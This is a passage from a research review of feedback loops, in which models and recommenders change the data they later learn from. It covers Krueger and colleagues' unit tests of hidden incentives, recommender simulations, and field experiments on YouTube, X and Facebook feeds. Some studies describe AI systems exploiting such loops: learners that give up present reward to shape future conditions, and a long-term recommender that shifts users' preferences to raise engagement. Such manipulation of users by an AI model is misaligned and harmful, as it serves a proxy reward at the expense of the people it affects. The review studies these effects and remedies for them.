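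In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. However, if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. For example, if both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an expected loss of about 1.25. Ordinary training should not produce this strategy, because within any single round the higher prediction only adds 0.25 to the loss.

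The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

An agent that always defects gets −½ per round. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 in the next round, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round. The designers want an agent that counts only its present reward, so it passes the test by defecting and fails by cooperating. "Cooperation" stands for any action that gives up reward now to improve the conditions in which the agent will act later.

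### Copying the successful learners

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second training process that acts on the results of the first. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every *T* steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was as short-sighted as before and had the same reward.

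Many of them now failed. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. A learner that cooperated earlier in an interval is better off at the end of it, so the outer loop tends to copy that learner and its inclination to cooperate, without any learner having to plan for this. When the team replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusted parameters to maximise total reward over the last *T* steps, the agents again cooperated, but only if *T* was greater than 1.

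Copying produced cooperation even when *T* was 1 and the outer loop compared rewards from only a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −½. If one member of a cooperative population switches to defecting, it gets ½ once and the outer loop copies it. In the next round, its earlier defection lowers its reward below that of the cooperators.

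The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The short-sighted form of Q-learning that the team used keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the agent's previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. If it repeats each move three-quarters of the time, both averages are −¼, and if it repeats itself more often, cooperating has the higher average.

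In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. That overstates how often the failure occurs, because only ten agents mostly cooperated in a larger set of 30 runs that included those five. Every agent also started with one invented memory of defecting and getting −½, and its opening round treated the previous move as cooperation. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. Once an agent had learned to cooperate, though, the cooperation could last, and it still appeared in runs of 50,000 steps.

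### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. With 100 learners and an interval of 10 steps, the outer loop compares scores before any learner returns to a copy it has changed. A learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive, which competes with it to be copied. Swapping therefore breaks Lehmann's condition for the spread of a costly constructing trait, which is that the benefit returns to the trait's carriers.

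Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was populations of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. A possible reason, based on Lehmann's model, is that after repeated copying in such a small group, the next learner to arrive is often a copy of the one that left, so the benefit still goes to the same parameters.

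Within the simulation, this meets all three parts of the test. Cooperators change their environment, the change affects which learners the outer loop copies, and later learners cooperate more. Context swapping is the control, because it lets learners change the environment and removes only their benefit from doing so.

### Agents that inherit a tendency to construct

An outer loop that copies successful learners is a small evolutionary process, but the environment in the prisoner's dilemma test remembers only one move. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, simulated evolving agents whose changes to the environment last longer. The world is a row of niches, and the state of each is a fixed baseline plus whatever the agents have added or removed. That constructed part, *b*, changes from one generation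 to the next by

b(g) = 0.5b(g−1) + Σa

where *a* is the contribution of each agent that reproduces in the niche, and can be negative. Half of the constructed part therefore survives each generation, which makes this a simple form of ecological inheritance. A higher state lets the niche hold more agents. Each agent has four genes: the state it prefers, how far from that state it can survive, its mutation rate, and how much it raises or lowers the state of its niche.

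When the world had only one niche, the population died out in all ten runs. The agents had been lowering the state of the niche in five runs and raising it in the other five. Raising it also led to extinction because the state swung too widely for the agents to adapt fast enough, even though they evolved a wider tolerance and kept a high mutation rate.

With more niches, extinction was rarer but still occurred:

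| Number of niches | Runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 |

According to the article's discussion, populations die out only when there is a single niche, but these counts contradict that. They do support the weaker claim that having another niche to move to helps populations survive. With ten runs per setting, the differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

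Agents in a larger world could leave a niche they had spoiled. The damage halves every generation, so only about 3 per cent remains after five. In one run with 100 niches, the population repeatedly degraded a strip of niches, moved to the strips on either side and came back once the original strip had recovered. That population also died out eventually, after some agents began to raise the state of their niches and the others could not adapt in time.

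The effect of construction also depended on how agents competed. When agents competed for places across the whole world, construction led them to evolve a wider tolerance. When they competed only within each niche, they evolved higher mutation rates instead, and agents in the same niche came to construct in much the same way. Both the niches and the agents' genes then grew less alike.

### A simulated news site

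Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. To represent people choosing outlets that suit them, the simulation then makes that type of reader more or less likely to visit, depending on how much it likes the top article. It also slightly raises that type's interest in the article's topic, to represent the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before.

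The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Twenty trials used ordinary training, and another 20 added an outer loop that copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps. The audience drifted in both cases, since the simulation's rules guarantee it, and usually narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the audience narrowed faster, and readers' interests moved faster and further.

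The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That is plausible, but the threshold is hard to interpret because accuracy here is partly a result of drift, since a narrower audience is easier to predict.

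Context swapping failed on the news site. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop and had little effect on the drift when there was one. The 20 audiences start out identical but diverge as their readers change, so recommendations that suit one audience may not suit the next. In the unit tests, the right behaviour was the same in every copy of the environment. Deployed recommenders have audiences that differ from the start, so the news site result is more relevant to them than the unit test results.

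### Fixed tastes and repeated training

Simulations of recommenders without an outer loop go back further. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied recommenders trained on choices that their own recommendations had influenced. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in each round. Each user then picked one item, based on a slightly imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it and on its rank in the recommendations. An item ranked second counted for 57 per cent as much as the same item ranked first.

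The team compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an "ideal" one that had access to every user's true tastes. Of the four, one recommended the most popular items, one recommended items with attributes that suited the user, one recommended items that the user's friends had chosen, and one recommended items that fitted patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation).

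The researchers measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and calculating the pair's Jaccard index. This is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen 30 items and share ten, the index is 10/50, or 0.2. They then subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender.

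When each recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the effect soon faded. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, users' choices became steadily more alike under all four common ones, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. The comparison isolates the feedback loop unusually well because the two conditions differ mainly in how often the recommender learns from its own effects. Users' tastes were fixed, however, so the recommenders could change only what users chose and what later versions learned from.

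The finding also depends on how one pairs the users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months replicating the study. They first paired users by their true tastes, which seemed the natural reading, and found that matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. The result reversed when they paired users by the recommender's estimate of their tastes, as Chaney and colleagues had. The two versions differed by one line in hundreds of lines of code. Random variation is unlikely to explain the reversal, since Winecoff and colleagues averaged 400 trials. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for such simulations, also uses 400 trials per recommender to replicate Chaney and colleagues' ten-trial study.

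Both measures are reasonable, but they are useful for different questions. If a recommender serves people well, those with similar tastes should choose similar things, so a high index for truly similar users can be a sign of success.

### Interests that feed on themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) made the opposite assumption about users. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click changes the interest by δ and a failure to click changes it by −δ, where each item has its own δ. If δ is 0.01, a user with μ = 1 clicks 73 per cent of the time, so their interest grows by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At μ = −1 it shrinks by the same amount on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to become stronger.

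Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Interests are weakly degenerate if they keep reaching new extremes but may return in between, and strongly degenerate if they move away permanently. They proved that a user's interest in an item the recommender keeps showing is weakly degenerate as long as it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and a steady average drift outwards at the extremes.

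They then compared five recommenders, each of which showed a user five out of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. From the fastest change in interests to the slowest, the order was:

1. a recommender that knew each item's δ and showed the items with the highest
2. one that knew the user's current interests exactly
3. Thompson sampling, a standard method that learns from clicks and tries uncertain items at random
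4. UCB, a standard method that gives priority to items it has rarely shown
5. random choice.

Every recommender except the one that chose at random soon narrowed the user's top interests to about five items. So greater accuracy made the narrowing worse, at least under these rules. A little randomness could also make it worse, because it helped a recommender find the items that reinforced themselves fastest, but more randomness slowed the narrowing down.

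The most effective remedy was a constant supply of new items. If the supply is limited, a recommender has to show some item repeatedly, which can cause a runaway change in the user's interest in it. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, random choice stopped the runaway change and UCB nearly did. Thompson sampling stopped it only when the pool grew by five items per step, the same number it showed per step. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge did not stop it at any growth rate tested.

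The theorems describe what follows if interests reinforce themselves, but no simulation of this kind can show that real people's interests do. Both teams assumed an answer in advance: Chaney and colleagues modeled users whose tastes were fixed, and Jiang and colleagues modeled users whose tastes would almost inevitably change. They also used different measures, one comparing users with each other and the other comparing a user with their past self. Winecoff and colleagues therefore warn against reading such studies as rival answers to one question. They cite a simulation by Guy Aridor and co-authors in which recommendations kept individual users from narrowing their choices but also made users more like each other.

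Winecoff and colleagues still see a use for unrealistic simulations. Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation looks nothing like a city, but it shows that a preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregation. By contrast, when engineers in the 1950s wanted to know what a dam would do to San Francisco Bay, they built a working model of the bay and calibrated it with measurements of the real water. A recommender simulation meant to forecast effects on real users needs similar calibration.

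### Preference shift under long planning

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to use records of what users saw and chose to learn how those users change. They tested the method on simulated users because they could check its estimates only in simulation.

Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Tastes drift towards whatever users expect will serve them well, a rule borrowed from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. Users also choose more consistently when their tastes lie in some parts of the circle, most of all near 270 degrees, and consistent users are easier to keep engaged. A recommender can therefore gain by shifting users' tastes towards those parts.

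The team trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the whole interaction. They scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, a proxy for natural change. The two "penalised" recommenders were trained to maximise the sum of all three scores.

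| Score of chosen items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items would have scored about zero on users' original tastes. It had moved most users to one part of the circle. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. In this simulation, planning therefore made a side effect that the short-sighted recommender already caused much larger.

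The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper calls this reduction slight, though a company might disagree. The penalty also combines three of the eight objectives that Carroll later analysed with other colleagues, and it shares their weaknesses.

The attempt to learn users' dynamics was fairly successful. Using only 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices, a neural network correctly ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the gap between their total scores at 6.0 when the true gap was 9.7, mostly because it overestimated the score of the unpenalised, manipulative recommender. Researchers could not check these estimates directly with real users, because they cannot observe tastes and can only compare predicted choices with actual ones. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that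 they chose a set-up in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their simulations show that such an incentive can have large effects, but do not measure how often it does.

### Individual and collective diversity

More recent simulations start from real purchase records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon histories of 2,191 people, with purchases in 1,561 product categories. It started with six months of real data, then simulated 24 months of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, the simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The team varied the probability of using the list, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 1.

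They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. They calculated it for each person's purchases to measure individual diversity, and for everyone's purchases combined to measure collective diversity. The two kinds of diversity moved in opposite directions for most of the seven recommenders. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini fell by 11 to 35 per cent, meaning that people's own purchases became more even. Collective diversity fell by up to 28 per cent as customers converged on the same products.

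Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, raised the average Jaccard index between customers by 110 per cent. It recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and at full adoption sales of all other categories stopped. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders, lowered the index by 33 per cent.

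The Gini coefficient used here for "individual diversity" covers only the items a person has already bought. Somebody who buys coffee and vitamins five times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Somebody who buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each scores 0.41, which counts as less diverse despite the 11 products. A falling Gini can therefore mean that people divide their purchases more evenly among a few favourites.

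In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and added listening records from the music service Last.fm. On Amazon, greater adoption again concentrated total demand. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the collective Gini changed little. Individual consumption was more even at high adoption, and much more even on Last.fm, but under SpectralCF this was because listeners spread their listening more evenly among artists they already played.

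The main new claim from Barlacchi and colleagues is that the feedback loop gradually erodes individual diversity, because individual consumption became less even from month to month at every adoption rate. Their data fit this conclusion poorly, since the decline also occurs at an adoption rate of 0, where simulated customers ignore the recommender completely. If the recommender were responsible, the decline should also be steeper at higher adoption rates, but on Amazon the curves have much the same shape at all of them. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of the options from a person's own past purchases and another 40 per cent from whatever is popular.

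The collective result on Amazon does pass this check, since demand concentrated faster at first when customers relied more on recommendations. But the simulation cannot separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of the recommendations themselves, because the recommender retrained every month in every run. Separating them would require more runs in which the recommender trained only once, as in Chaney and colleagues' comparison.

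## Experiments and measurements on deployed recommenders and predictors

A simulation shows how a recommender would affect people if they responded as the simulation's programmers assumed. Researchers have to change what some people see and compare them with a control group to learn how real people respond. The feedback loop has three links: the system changes what people do or think, their changed behaviour alters the training data, and training on those data changes the system. Most field experiments test only the first link, and they tend to find clear effects on what people choose but little or no effect on what they believe.

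### Performative power

Performative power is a measure of how far a platform can steer people. In the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, z(u) is the data that person *u* produces now, such as a click, and z_f(u) is what that person would produce if the platform took action *f*, such as changing its ranking. Then

P = the maximum over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Whoever measures a platform's performative power chooses which of its actions to consider and how to define the distance between two outcomes. Suppose the distance is 1 if a person clicks a different link and 0 otherwise. If the most powerful change considered would make 30 in every 100 people click a different link, the platform's performative power is 0.3.

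An experiment with a single action gives a lower limit on *P*, because the platform might have a more powerful action available. The limit holds only if people do not influence one another, since otherwise an effect on a few users might not carry over to everyone. That assumption is fair for searches, because people rarely see each other's clicks, but doubtful for social networks.

The formula averages distances, so opposite changes do not cancel. If a new ranking made half of a platform's users five points warmer towards a political party and the other half five points colder, the average effect would be zero but the performative power would be five. Most experiments report average effects, so a result near zero does not show that a platform has little power over its users.

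Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of online search in *An engine not a camera*. Their browser extension randomly rearranged people's search results in the background, as an update to the search algorithm might. Consistently moving the top result down reduced its clicks by as much as 66 per cent.

The team used this figure in a thought experiment based on the European Commission's antitrust case over Google's treatment of rival price-comparison sites. Suppose that 80 per cent of a rival's traffic comes through Google, that 70 per cent of those visits occur while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect in those positions is a fifth smaller than 66 per cent. Google could then influence

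0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30 per cent of the rival's traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a conservative lower bound. It is safer to treat it as an illustration, because some of the inputs are assumptions and 66 per cent is the largest distortion the team found.

Performative power also limits what a company can gain by steering its data. A company without it can only fit its model to the world as it is. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies with interchangeable services have none. But even a company with great power over clicks might not train on them, so a large *P* establishes only that the company can change what users click, not that those clicks affect its later models.

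### Choices and attitudes on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured people's choices and attitudes in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and real recommendations.

In the first three, each person saw a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations shared the previous video's political slant in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about their views a week before and right after.

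The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. If people had picked at random, the different mix of recommendations would have shifted their choices by about 12 points.

Participants' attitudes barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), but nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one experiment, in which the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos, also produced no substantial polarisation.

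Moderates' views depended on which starting video they saw, so the videos themselves could persuade people. This makes it less likely that the survey was too crude to register a change. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on small vulnerable groups or other topics.

Even so, the results are good evidence that a recommender can change its data without changing users' attitudes. A company that trained on the viewing records would see more partisan choices from people who had received slanted recommendations, and might mistake the effect of the recommendations for a difference in taste. Chaney and Stewart worked on both this study and the earlier simulation in which users with fixed tastes behaved more alike as the recommender retrained. The null result on attitudes does not contradict that simulation, because the effect there did not depend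 on attitudes changing.

### Reordering real feeds

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), they found no effect on polarisation or various other political attitudes from showing posts in chronological order, reducing reshared posts, demoting like-minded sources or removing political advertisements. Researchers have since used browser extensions to test their own rankings without a platform's help.

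In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment that altered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. They first reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days, and those in a treatment group then used altered feeds for seven. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

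One experiment moved hostile posts down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent. The other inserted more of them, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. The table gives the differences from the control groups on scales of 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
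| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on emotions were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly. The effects on warmth after the experiment were small and uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. This uncertainty makes it hard to say why a 23 per cent increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91 per cent cut.

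Piccardi and colleagues also measured behaviour that a platform would record, and found no significant difference in reposts, likes, replies or time spent on X. They infer that any effect is probably small. However, the repost rate was 1.07 per cent among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52 per cent in the corresponding control group. Because the experiment couldn't distinguish this roughly twofold difference from chance, it is weak evidence that the second link is absent.

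Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

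Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

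The polarisation result was significant at the 5 per cent level, but it was one of ten main outcomes, so it would not be strong evidence on its own. It is more believable because all five estimates were in the same direction and the effect was close in size to those in earlier experiments. The team could alter only desktop feeds, so a change that also covered phones might have a larger effect.

The new rankings also reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are small, but they are direct evidence for the second link, because time on a platform is behaviour that its owner can record and train on.

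### What remains after the algorithm is switched off

Most of these experiments started with people who had already used a platform's algorithm, perhaps for years. If its effects last, removing it for a few weeks will make little difference. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) could separate the effect of switching an algorithm on from that of switching it off, because X users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

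The team randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
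|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The second comparison had three times as many people as the first, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Neither change had a significant effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

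Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed people posts from accounts they did not follow, and it favoured political activists and conservative content. Some people then followed conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after switching the algorithm off, so the activists' posts would keep appearing in their chronological feeds.

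The best evidence for this comes from the chronological feeds. For several hundred participants, the team recorded the posts that both feeds would show, regardless of which one the person used. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The algorithm does not rank the chronological feed, so it must have had this effect by changing which accounts people followed. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds did not differ in this way.

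Users' lists of followed accounts are the closest match to ecological inheritance in the field evidence. Like soil altered by worms, a list continues to have effects after the process that changed it has ended. Any later recommender that uses followed accounts will start from a list that an earlier one helped to shape.

The evidence for this is still thin. The share of people following a conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent in groups of fewer than 300, a difference of about ten people. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the team could not measure how fast the effect fades. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more educated than the rest, and used X more heavily. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for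 control, could contribute to it.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting lists of followed accounts also explain why Meta's chronological feed had no political effect in 2020, even though it substantially changed the political content people saw. They point out that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook entirely did reduce polarisation. This fits their explanation, because leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. But leaving also removes everything else on the platform, so the reduction could have another cause.

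### Producers who adapt to the ranking

A ranking rule also puts pressure on the people who write posts and make videos. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a standard model of how people respond to a predictor, and it applies naturally to producers. A producer whose content is *x* changes it to whichever x′ gives the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where *f* is the benefit the ranking gives and *c* is the cost of changing. If a more outraged headline would bring a publisher readers worth 10 and cost 6 in lost reputation, the publisher writes it. If the cost were 12, the publisher would not. When many producers make the same calculation, the recommender's next training set contains different content.

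Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. An outlet that wanted more readers would have had a reason to write more like an activist, but these figures do not show whether any outlet did.

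Stray and colleagues write that other researchers have observed creators changing their behaviour in response to algorithms. They expect creators' incentives to add to the effect of a platform-wide change, possibly more than users' influence on one another would. Their own experiment could not test this because only the participants saw the altered feeds, so politicians and journalists had almost no incentive to change what they wrote.

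A ranking can change the mix of content on a platform even if each producer keeps writing the same kind of material. If the ranking gives activists more readers, for example, they may post more, and discouraged news outlets may post less. In Price's equation, the selection term covers these shifts in how much each producer contributes, and the last term covers changes in what a given producer makes. Researchers could measure both by following the same producers before and after a platform changes its ranking and comparing them with similar producers elsewhere.

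Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the model of the calculating producer predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that real populations often do not show. They also report that if only some people respond strategically, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach.

### From changed behaviour back to the system

Researchers have used automated accounts that imitate viewers to test how viewing behavior affects recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran 100,000 of these accounts on YouTube and concluded that the recommender directed right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and co-authors gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, then had some of the accounts switch to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations to those accounts soon stopped reflecting the earlier extreme viewing.

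This evidence suggests that a viewing history loses its influence much faster than a list of followed accounts, which changes only when somebody edits it. A viewer's past choices on YouTube would then be a weak form of ecological inheritance, at least for viewers who change their habits. However, the experiments studied different platforms, and automated accounts have no tastes for a recommender to influence.

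These experiments also do not establish the third link. A recommender can respond to a person's history even if its parameters stay the same, because the history is one of its inputs. To show that the system itself had changed, researchers would have to give the same history to versions trained on different users' data.

Stray and colleagues' extension could partly test whether the platforms' recommenders adapted to people's behaviour under the new rankings. The extension intercepted the 30 to 50 posts that each platform sent, then reordered them. If the recommenders adapted, the original lists should have become more different between the treatment and control groups over the six months. If the platforms kept sending both groups the same mix, the new rankings changed people slightly but did not change what the recommenders chose for them.

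### Schools and hospitals

Predictors used by public institutions raise a different problem, because the institutions often use them to prevent the predicted outcome. A school that identifies a likely dropout hopes to keep the student enrolled, which would make the prediction wrong.

Wisconsin's public schools have for years used an early-warning system that predicts each student's risk of dropping out. Juan Perdomo and co-authors analysed nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently using only information about students' schools and districts, without individual scores.

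Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a warning system's success. If teachers can do little for the students it identifies, its predictions come true and its training data change little. If the help works, many of those students graduate and its predictions appear wrong.

A successful intervention can cause the next model to underestimate risk. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of hospital patients would be readmitted without follow-up care and 20 per cent with it. A model retrained on records of patients who received this care would estimate the group's risk at 20 per cent. If the hospital offers follow-up only to patients with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, the group loses that care and its readmission rate returns to 40 per cent. The hospital can avoid this by recording who received follow-up and predicting each patient's risk without follow-up.

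Fybish and Susnjak distinguish this from a change in who appears in the data. A system that sorts patients by urgency might alter when and where people seek treatment, even though the relation between symptoms and illnesses stays the same. Patients may also respond strategically, for example by exaggerating their symptoms at discharge because they know high-risk patients receive more care. Each of these changes could spoil a later model's data, but Fybish and Susnjak use the hospital cases to illustrate mechanisms and do not measure how often they occur.

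### Why simulations and experiments differ

Barlacchi and colleagues write that online experiments reveal little about long-run feedback loops because platforms restrict access and researchers can usually watch for only a short time. They also write that large experiments have reached opposite conclusions, contrasting the Meta research, which found no effect on attitudes, with a study that found chains of recommendations leading to extreme YouTube channels. But these results can both be true, because the YouTube study measured which channels the site recommended and where people commented, not whether recommendations changed anyone's views.

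Much of the apparent conflict between simulations and experiments arises because simulations usually track consumption, whereas the best-known experiments measure beliefs. When Liu and colleagues measured both, consumption shifted but beliefs mostly did not. Researchers who build simulations also choose how strongly the simulated users respond, and some choose rules that make a runaway feedback loop almost inevitable.

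A short experiment can also miss much of an effect. In the mathematical example of a coin with a memory, a single round of observation showed only a tenth of a new model's eventual effect. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was probably long enough for effects to level off, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. This may be right for users facing a fixed ranking, but it does not cover producers, who had no reason to adjust, or a recommender that keeps retraining on the results.

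Ordinary randomised experiments can also miss a feedback loop. Suppose a platform gives 1 per cent of its users a new ranking but trains a single recommender on everyone's clicks. Whatever the recommender learns from that 1 per cent also affects the other 99 per cent, so comparing the two groups leaves out most of the effect of retraining, however long the experiment lasts.

A platform could solve this by running two recommenders for a year and training each only on its own users' data. A third group, whose recommender was never retrained, would serve as the control, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. The platform would need to assign whole language communities or regions, not individuals, so that friends see similar feeds and producers have a reason to adapt. At the end, it could test all three on the same new users to see whether the recommenders had come to behave differently.

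The platform could then give everyone the same feed and track how quickly the groups' choices, attitudes and followed accounts became similar again. If the differences vanished within days, the platform could undo an unwanted effect by changing the ranking. If the groups stayed different for years because they followed different accounts, it would also have to repair the lists of followed accounts.

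## Laboratory experiments with language models

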